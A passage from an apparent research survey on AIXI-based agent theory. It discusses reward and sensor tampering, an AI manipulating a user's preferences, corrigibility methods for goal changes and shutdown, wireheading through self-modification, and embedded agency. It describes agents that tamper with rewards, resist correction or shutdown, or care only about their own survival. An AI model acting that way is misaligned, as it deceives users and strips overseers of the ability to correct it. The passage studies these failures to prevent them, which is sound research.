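The agent's expected utility is the reward, so it has the same reason to tamper with its sensor as any reward maximizer. In a chess example, the true utility function assigns −1 to a lost game and has a prior probability of 2/3, while a second function assigns +1 and has a prior probability of 1/3. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to read 1. It treats this reading as proof that the second function is right, so it values the lost game at 1.

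Everitt and Hutter solve this with a constraint that uses two predictions of the reward. The first, $B(r \mid s)$, is what the agent expects its sensor to show. The second, $C(r \mid s)$, is the total prior probability of the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that could result. After the tampering, the sensor will certainly read 1, but only a third of the prior supports that reading, so the agent may not tamper. For permitted actions, they prove that the value reduces to

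$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\, u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the calculation. Losing on purpose is now worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, which is less than the 0 for a neutral position. A similar constraint would stop the household robot from forcing the answer "second", since that answer has a prior probability of only one half.

The designer doesn't need to list the ways to tamper. But the two predictions have to agree whenever the sensor works, or the constraint will also forbid actions that don't tamper. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out the prior $C(u)$ from a few states where the designer knows the sensor works. In a toy experiment with ten utility functions and seven reward levels, two well-chosen states were enough. A reward maximizer in the same experiment always chose the delusion with the highest reward, while the constrained agent avoided it. The theorem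 covers only one action followed by one reward, so it doesn't yet apply to an agent that learns and acts over a long life.

### Preferences that the agent can change

All these definitions assume that there is a right utility function to discover. But people's preferences change, and the agent itself may change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100. After seeing some, Bob believes in them and rates each further one at +100.

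A system that scores each step by Bob's opinion at that step turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because it loses 100 once and then gains 100 each time. A system that always uses Bob's initial opinion leaves him alone. But if Bob already believes the theories when the system starts, this system keeps showing them to him forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whether the earlier or the later Bob's opinion counts. Each one either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal behavior. The numbers alone don't determine which opinion should count, because the same numbers could describe a teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to love music. Using what Bob would have wanted without the system gives the agent a fixed target, but it rules out changes that Bob would have been glad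 of later.

### Accepting a new goal

Another approach tries only to make the agent accept changes to its goal, without requiring every change to be an inference. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* illustrates the options with a robot that should collect diamonds but starts with a goal that mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the goal if the robot passes by. If the robot pursues its present goal and anticipates the correction, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though its present goal will last forever, it has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects the goal on the way. A direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user first to find out what to collect.

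The paper suggests combining the last two designs. The agent would learn its goal through an uninfluenceable process, but plan as if nobody would ever replace that process. It would then have no reason to stop people from replacing the process.

Armstrong's 2015 paper instead compensates the agent for the change. When a signal switches the agent from utility function $u$ to $v$, its overall utility becomes

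$$v - E(v \mid \text{switch}) + E(u \mid \text{no switch})$$

If the agent expects 0.9 from keeping $u$ and 0.4 from $v$, the compensation is 0.5. It then expects 0.9 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking or causing the signal. The signal needs a tiny chance of failing for the second expectation to be defined. The drawback is that the agent will sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. It also has no reason to protect the equipment that receives the signal, or to give up anything for an honest answer.

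*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) extends the method to agents that behave as if a particular event could never happen, without having false beliefs about it. But such methods can be fragile. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version for a shutdown button, in which the agent receives the reward it would expect once it has reached the place where someone can press the button. The agent may still detour around that place. If the designer instead keeps it exactly indifferent, nothing determines which option it chooses.

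*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) breaks the tie with a small bonus, $\delta$, for accepting updates to the agent's goal. The agent can refuse these updates without penalty. Its new goal scores each action by the value it would have under the old goal if the agent refused all updates, and adds $\delta$ if the agent accepts them. The table gives an example.

| Action | Old goal | New goal |
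|---|---|---|
| Work, refuse updates | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Work, accept updates | 0.5 | 0.9 + $\delta$ |
| Block the update channel, then work; refuse updates | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Block the update channel, then work; accept updates | 0.8 | 0.8 + $\delta$ |

The agent works and accepts updates. It judges each action only by its immediate score, so its choices don't depend on which goal it will have later. Hudson proves that this doesn't reduce performance before an update request arrives, provided that the old goal assigns no value to being kept and that the same actions have the same results whatever the agent's goal. Blocking an update must also lower the agent's score at least slightly, or the agent might block one by chance. In tests with language models, writing a version of the method into the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid shutdown.

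Hudson's agent accepts corrections but doesn't seek them, and people still have to know which goal to send it. A value learner does seek information about which goal is right, so the two designs address different parts of the problem.

### The scale of each utility function

A value learner adds up numbers from different utility functions, and this causes a difficulty even if the learning process is perfect. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change what it recommends on its own, and nor does adding a constant. So nothing that an owner says or does to express one function's preferences can reveal its scale. But the scale affects the sum. In the household example, the first function reached 0.4 and the second 1:

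| What the robot does | Original | First function × 10 | First function + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the first without asking | 0.2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Serves the second without asking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Asks honestly | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Forces "first", and $P_2$ accepts it | 0.4 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Forces "second", and $P_2$ accepts it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the multiplication, a robot that can't ask serves the first function instead of the second, and one with a lax rule forces the opposite answer. Adding a constant raises the first three rows by the same 0.5, because the first function has an average probability of one half in all of them, so the ranking changes only when the agent can rig the result. An unriggable process therefore removes the problem with added constants, but not the one with multiplication.

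*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same problem for an agent that divides its credence between ethical theories. If one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight. According to the paper, theories as different as utilitarianism and duty-based ethics probably have no common scale. It suggests adding up values only across theories that can be compared, and handling the rest by another method.

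*Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* points out that a single agent unsure of its own utility function at least has no bargaining problem, since its only opponent is itself. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* sets each function's scale by the expected utilities of all the policies the agent could follow. One method in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* gives every function the same maximum and the same minimum, which would multiply the robot's first function by 2.5. Asking honestly, forcing one answer and forcing the other would then each be worth 1. The robot would gain nothing by forcing an answer, but it might still do so if asking took slightly longer.

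Another method gives every function the same maximum and the same mean. Suppose there are 100 policies. One function gives 1 to a single policy and 0 to the others, while a second gives 0 to a single policy and 1 to the others. The first function's maximum is 0.99 above its mean, and the second's is 0.01 above. Rescaling makes these gaps equal, which multiplies the weight of the second function's one prohibition by 99 relative to the first function. Armstrong notes that the methods agree if the functions are mirror images of each other. Otherwise, the designer has to choose between them, partly on moral grounds.

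### The pool and its prior

The pool has to contain an adequate function, which suggests making it as large as possible. One could follow Solomonoff and include every computable utility function with values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of $2^{-K(U)}$. As with environments, an algorithm can't list exactly these functions, only the larger class of functions that some program approximates from below. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether priors of this kind over environments and utility functions would be consistent enough for their theorem.

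Bounded functions keep the expected utilities finite, but their combination may lack the continuity that Wyeth and Hutter use to guarantee a best policy, even if every function in the pool is continuous. If an owner's answer can come at any time and change the score of everything before it, events after cycle $n$ can affect the utility just as much however large $n$ is.

A prior over utility functions also lacks the main safeguard of a prior over environments. Experience removes a short program that predicts percepts wrongly, but a short, wrong utility function keeps its weight unless $P_2$ counts something as evidence against it. Suppose "clean pictures" takes ten fewer bits than "clean floors", which makes it 1,024 times as probable at the start. Suppose also that $P_2$ makes the owner 99 times as likely to reject a covered dirty floor under "clean floors". Two such rejections, treated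 as independent evidence, raise the probability of "clean floors" to about 90 percent. But the ratio stays at 1,024 to 1 until someone asks about a covered floor.

Some very short functions are especially troublesome:

- A function that gives every history a utility of 1 has no effect on an unriggable learner. But a riggable learner would like nothing better than evidence for it, since it would then have maximum utility whatever it did.
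- A function that adds up the observed rewards fits every reward the agent could receive, tampered or not. Everitt and Hutter hope that such functions will have too little prior weight to matter. In a pool of functions on histories, however, adding up a number from each percept takes a very short program.
- A copy of the right function on a tenth of the scale takes only a few more bits. No preference the owner expresses can distinguish it from the original, so the prior ends up deciding how much the function counts.

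Learning from people's behavior instead of their answers raises another problem, because different wishes can lead to the same behavior. An owner who leaves the floor dirty may want it clean but be too tired to clean it, or may not care. To tell these apart, $P_2$ needs a model of how people turn their wishes into actions, including their mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this model a planner and proves that any utility function fits any behavior when paired with a suitable planner.

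Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring short programs doesn't favor the sensible pair, because some absurd pairs need little more than a description of the behavior. In one, the planner produces the observed behavior whatever the goal, and the utility function is zero everywhere. In another, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate utility, and the utility function gives 1 to whatever the person does, like the $U_\pi$ in Dewey's proof that every agent is an O-maximizer. A sensible pair also has to describe human biases, so it takes a longer program.

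Reversing the sign of both the planner and the utility function also leaves the behavior the same. If the reversal adds five bits to the program, a utility function exactly opposite to the owner's wishes has 1/32 of the weight of the correct one, and further observation will never reduce that fraction. The argument is only partly formal, since one can build a reference machine on which the sensible pair has a one-bit program. But a designer would already have to know the sensible pair to choose that machine.

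Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the rule of evidence needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that can't be learned from observation alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone else is being irrational. Putting them into a program may require a better account of what values are. Kaj Sotala, in a paper summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), argues that the standard concept of preference is insufficient and proposes a definition based on how the brain represents value.

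## Agents that are part of the world they act on

The formulas in the previous sections assume that nothing in the environment can alter the process that turns the agent's histories into actions. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating them. A cleaning robot is more like a character in the game. The computer that chooses its actions is in the same house as the floor it cleans, so a burst pipe can damage both.

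### What AIXI cannot expect of itself

AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of those environments contains AIXI. AIXI can still learn, because its prior takes its actions as given. But it can't learn anything about its future choices, since its formula sets every later action to the best one.

Suppose the robot lifts vases to dust under them, and its gripper is so loose that it drops 40 percent of them. AIXI can learn this because the same action sometimes leaves the vase whole and sometimes breaks it. Now suppose the gripper works, but a faulty memory chip makes the robot output "let go" in 40 percent of the cases where "put it back" would be best. AIXI's programs correctly predict that letting go breaks the vase, but none of them predicts that the robot will let go. The missing probability in AIXI's prior can represent death, but it doesn't describe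 this fault, because the robot is still choosing actions, only worse ones.

Defenders of AIXI reply that it can still learn to avoid most physical dangers. One of its hypotheses is a program in which all reward ends once a hammer hits a certain metal box, and AIXI could come to believe this program after watching hammers hit other boxes. It can't safely test the idea on its own box, but any other agent that learns by trial and error in a world with traps has the same problem. This is a good reply for damage that ends the agent's life or weakens its body, but it doesn't cover damage that changes how the agent chooses.

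### Predicting later actions instead of assuming the best

In a 2011 chapter, Dewey distinguishes an agent, which is a function from histories to actions, from an agent implementation, which is a physical machine that computes this function as long as nothing destroys or alters it. Dewey thinks the distinction may not be worth making for narrow systems but matters for very capable ones, which can model, defend and improve their own machinery.

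This is why Dewey's rule for choosing actions has no maximizations after the first. With two cycles left, AIXI's rule gives the first action the value

$$\sum_{e_1} P(e_1 \mid a_1)\, \max_{a_2} \sum_{e_2} P(e_2 \mid a_1 e_1 a_2)\, U(h)$$

and Dewey's rule gives it

$$\sum_{e_1} P(e_1 \mid a_1) \sum_{a_2} P(a_2 \mid a_1 e_1) \sum_{e_2} P(e_2 \mid a_1 e_1 a_2)\, U(h)$$

AIXI's rule maximizes over the second action, whereas Dewey's averages over the second actions that the agent might take. Dewey credits the idea to Peter de Blanc. If $P$ assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing the best second action, the two rules give the same result.

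They disagree about the robot with the faulty chip. In the first cycle, it can either dust the low shelves, for a utility of 0.7 whatever it does next, or lift a vase. If it lifts the vase, in the second cycle it can put it back, for a utility of 1, or let go, for a utility of 0. It can also replace the chip before lifting the vase, which reduces the utility by 0.05 and lowers the chance of letting go from 40 to 5 percent.

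| First action | Value under AIXI's rule | Value under Dewey's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dust the low shelves | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lift the vase | 1 | 0.6 |
| Replace the chip, then lift the vase | 0.95 | 0.90 |

AIXI's rule lifts the vase immediately and gets 0.6 on average, less than the low shelves would have given. It assigns no benefit to repairing the chip that makes the choices, because it already assumes the choices will be perfect, whereas Dewey's rule replaces the chip.

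A drawback is that the agent now depends on forecasts of its own behavior. Suppose someone replaced the chip last week, but $P$ still predicts that the robot will let go 40 percent of the time. The robot dusts the low shelves and gets 0.7 when it could have had 1. Since it never lifts a vase, its history may never show that the forecast is out of date. This resembles the short program that stopped AIXI from exploring, except that here the untested belief is about the agent itself. The approach is also circular, because $P$ has to forecast the output of a rule that uses $P$.

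### Whether an agent would change its own goal

A machine that can replace its chips may also be able to replace its utility function. Dewey argues against expecting it to do so, because the agent would evaluate the change with its current utility function, $U$. Suppose a robot's $U$ assigns 0.6 to each cycle of cleaning and the robot discounts with $\gamma = 0.9$, so that cleaning forever is worth 6. The robot could install a new function that gives every cycle a utility of 1, whatever happens. Its future would be worth 10 under the new function, but it would no longer have any reason to clean, and a future of dirty floors is worth almost nothing under its current $U$, compared with 6 for cleaning.

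The argument holds only if the agent foresees that it will behave differently after the change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses what happens when it doesn't. In the paper's model, each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the utility function or policy the agent will use from the next cycle on. The paper compares three kinds of agent, and the table applies its definitions to a robot that cleans in the present cycle and may install the new function at the same time. In this example, a robot with the new function does nothing.

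| Agent | Evaluates the future with | Expects later actions to follow | Value of keeping $U$ | Value of replacing $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have then | Its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present $U$ | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present $U$ | The policy it will have then | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent always wants the new function, and would even if it foresaw the effect on its later actions. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that submits its moves as text. Through a bug in the interface, it can submit a command that sets its utility to 1 forever, after which it only needs to make sure that nobody reverses the change. They warn that such an agent may end up caring only about its own survival.

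The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change because it expects to go on cleaning under either function, so it might install the new one by accident. An agent that plans with AIXI's alternating maxima is ignorant in this way, since it assumes that all its later actions will maximize its present utility. So the argument that an agent protects its goal works for Dewey's version of the rule, provided $P$ forecasts the effects of the change correctly, but not for AIXI's.

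Only the realistic agent reliably preserves its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will also choose optimally by the original utility function in the situations the agent reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as installing a faster program that behaves the same way. Its utility function doesn't need to punish self-modification. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because these agents maximize the same quantity that measures performance.

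Hibbard proved an earlier version of this result in 2012. The agent in his proof also chooses an action and a next policy together, and it evaluates both with its current utility function. Switching to another policy could be strictly better only if that policy made a better choice than the agent's own after some possible percept. But the agent's own policy makes the best choice after every history, so there is no such percept. The proof assumes a constant discount rate, an environment that can't read or alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues object that, because of the last assumption, the result shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

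Preserving a goal is an advantage only if the goal is right. A realistic agent resists correction by its designers, so the methods in the previous section for accepting a new goal have to work around its incentives. If its designers want it to learn by replacing one utility function with another, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Dewey's value learner avoids this because new evidence changes the weights in its formula but not the formula itself. An agent that explores by taking a random action once in a thousand cycles also has a reason to delete the code that does this, if each random action lowers its expected utility. The guarantees for AIQI, Kim and Lee's model-free agent, depend on such random actions.

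### Small mistakes and proofs of safety

The theorem also requires perfect optimization. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the model to imperfect agents and treats an agent with unlimited ability to modify itself as the worst case. Suppose the robot accepts any change whose loss it currently estimates at less than 0.01. It could then install a program that cleans for 61 cycles and stops forever, because the estimated loss is only $6 \times 0.9^{61}$, a little under 0.01. Self-modification lets the robot commit to stopping while the estimated loss is still small. A robot that couldn't change its program would choose again in cycle 61, when the loss from stopping would be 6, and would keep cleaning.

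One response is to allow only changes that the agent can prove safe. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its current utility function. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a similar agent that reasons about its successors as part of the environment. In one naive version, the agent can postpone an important task forever, because in every cycle it can prove that a successor will do it. In a stricter version, it can't approve even obviously safe rewrites. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that a successor relying on the same system is safe. Fallenstein and Soares show that under certain assumptions about the world, their agent can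 at least justify changes that leave most of its design intact.

### When the world can read the agent's program

Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) had examined the case where it can. The agent in that paper closely resembles AIXI, but its environment has read-only access to its description and can therefore base rewards on that description as well as on the agent's actions. Orseau and Ring use this setup to ask whether the four kinds of agents from their delusion-box paper would modify themselves to their own detriment.

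The test is a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an agent that can get a higher reward than it could in any other way, but only by making itself unable to choose any further actions. Suppose the cleaning robot, whose work is worth 6, receives an offer of 1 per cycle forever, worth 10, for replacing its program with one that always outputs 0. If the robot believes the offer is genuine with probability $q$, accepting is worth $10q$, so it accepts when $q$ is above 0.6. If it accepts and the offer is false, it gets nothing and can't recover.

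The gambit doesn't contradict Dewey's argument, because the robot still judges the change by its present utilities. But it shows that an agent may give up its ability to act while serving its original goal perfectly. In Hibbard's proof, two policies that take the same action face the same probabilities for the next percept, which excludes environments that read the agent's program and respond to it. Everitt and colleagues also exclude these environments, by assuming that the agent's forecasts of percepts don't depend on its modifications. That is a strong assumption for a robot whose owner inspects its code and switches off any version that looks disobedient.

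In the delusion-box paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's program. For a reward-seeking agent that already controls its inputs, the only remaining danger is that something will change its code. It therefore behaves as a survival agent and avoids the places where this could happen. The self-modifying chess program ends up in much the same position, although it changes its utility function rather than its percepts.

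### Agents that predict themselves

Dewey's rule needs a $P$ that can predict the agent's own choices, and Self-AIXI provides one. It keeps one mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be following. In each cycle it takes the action with the highest expected return, assuming that its later actions will follow the predicted policy. This is Dewey's rule with a particular $P$ and with rewards as the utility.

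Like AIQI, Self-AIXI needs a grain of truth for these forecasts to become accurate. Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the true policy to the list of hypotheses doesn't work. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow. The first agent's best policy isn't on the second agent's list, so the second adds it. This changes the second agent's beliefs and hence its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. Adding it there changes the first agent's best policy, which may again be missing from the second agent's list. The process ends only with a class of hypotheses that already contains the best policies of agents whose beliefs are based on that class.

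Reflective oracles, which Kim and Lee used for AIQI, make such a class possible. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI that uses them, an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. It is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include other agents like itself. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate the agent without an error tolerance set in advance. No one has shown as good a result for AIXI. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what the theory implies about an agent trying to make itself faster or smarter.

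Wyeth and Hutter study the more direct approach of applying the universal prior to actions and percepts together. Researchers had usually assumed that the resulting agent, joint AIXI, fails, but hadn't proved it. Wyeth and Hutter show that its predictions go wrong in a particular environment. They also prove, more generally, that no fixed number of bits limits how far the joint prior's loss can exceed that of AIXI's prior. They attribute this to the update, which gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the agent's actions well, even if those hypotheses predict percepts poorly.

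They mention a possible repair, which is to keep hypotheses about whole histories, actions included, but update each hypothesis's weight only on how well it predicted percepts. The resulting mixture dominates both AIXI's prior and the joint one, so on any history its total loss exceeds that of either prior by at most a constant. This is a promising result about prediction, but it doesn't yet show how well an agent with this mixture would act.

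Meulemans and colleagues go further and treat the link between an agent's choices and its surroundings as useful information. Their agents have beliefs about universes, each of which describes the agent and its environment together. A universe can include a hammer that changes how the robot chooses, which AIXI's hypotheses can't include. It can also contain other agents that resemble the robot. If describing a robot takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated robots takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes only a little over 1,000. A prior that gives more weight to short programs therefore gives more weight to universes where similar agents are common. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

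This changes what the agent does when it meets a copy of itself. Suppose two robots must each decide, without communicating, whether to share a charger or grab it. If both share, each gets 2, and if both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other robot's choice as independent, with a probability $q$ of sharing, values grabbing at $1 + 2q$ and sharing at $2q$, so it always grabs. An agent that expects the other robot to make the same choice with probability $s$ values them at

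$$\text{share: } 2s, \qquad \text{grab: } s + 3(1-s) = 3 - 2s$$

and it shares when $s$ is above 0.75. If both robots are exact copies and know it, they both share and get 2 instead of 1.

Philosophers call the second way of reasoning evidential decision theory, because it treats a choice as evidence about the rest of the world. Causal decision theory counts only the choice's effects, so by its standard both robots should grab. Joint AIXI reasons evidentially when it treats a press it is considering as evidence that the button gives a reward. Whether this is a mistake depends on where the correlation comes from. A copy tends to choose as the robot chooses, but a button's wiring doesn't normally depend on who decides to press it. An agent that has to learn to tell these cases apart may confuse them at first.

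In the paper's main theorem about behavior, Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents, if their hypotheses include the truth, approach a state in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. They call this state a subjective embedded equilibrium. The beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes, so reaching an equilibrium based on the true correlations requires additional conditions. To supply the hypotheses, they construct a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, and prove that it exists. It is an alternative to reflective oracles, but the agents based on it are still idealized.

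### Repairing AIXI or starting somewhere else

All of these proposals keep AIXI's method of weighting programs by length but change what the programs describe. AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organization, focuses on this kind of work. It plans to model the risks of advanced AI, and possible remedies, as variants of AIXI, then test the conclusions on agents built from language models. It hopes to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence would be an existential risk, and to develop cautious variants of AIXI, inspired by Michael Cohen's work, into agents that accept correction. It is also interested in how agents learn in environments that none of their hypotheses describe. It doesn't plan to train language models to behave more like AIXI.

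The program rests on the belief that agents that keep learning from reward over long periods will come to resemble AIXI as they grow more capable. AIXI Labs acknowledges that this claim needs to be more rigorous. Wyeth provisionally holds the more modest view that AIXI is the simplest model that contains the problems of aligning a superintelligence. Critics object that AIXI solves the wrong problem. People use rewards to signal what they want, and developers keep using a training method only if the signal works. On this view, a theory in which agents eventually disregard the signal's meaning may be a poor guide to systems that developers select for responding to it.

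Some also doubt that AIXI's framework can describe self-improvement at all. A real machine may need to acquire new hardware and rewrite its own design, which AIXI never needs to do. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* considers connecting the output of AIXI*tl*, the resource-limited version, to its own source code. One commenter replies that the machine would be AIXI*tl* only in its first cycle. It would start without a good model of self-modification, so it would very probably replace itself with a program that does nothing useful. The commenter adds that any agent that starts without detailed knowledge of its environment has this problem, not just AIXI*tl*.

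Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, start with the environment instead of the agent. They define a measure of intelligence for an agent whose environment computes it, can modify it, and limits its time and space. In the most extreme version, the agent is a set of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter think that this captures every problem of being part of the world, but doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. They leave aside two more radical departures. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent chooses a whole policy in advance instead of updating on what it observes. In Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses are about which computations the universe is running.

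*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a world that runs the agent. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid that can carry out any computation. Each cell in the grid turns black or white according to its eight neighbors, and an agent is a finite pattern of cells. The paper proves that if the only outside cells that affect the pattern are its inputs, the pattern behaves like an ordinary agent that receives observations and sends actions to an environment it can only partly see.

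The loop of actions and percepts therefore reappears, as long as nothing else interferes with the pattern. Unlike AIXI, which can consider every program that fits its history, a pattern in the grid is always smaller than its world, so it has to keep replacing what it has learned. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore give it a different objective, which rewards behavior that keeps becoming more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past experience. An agent that stops learning does badly by this standard, however large it is. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain this behavior, while deep linear networks did better as they grew. The objective measures continual learning, not what a designer wants done, so a robot that pursued it would still need a $U$ that specifies what to do about the floor.
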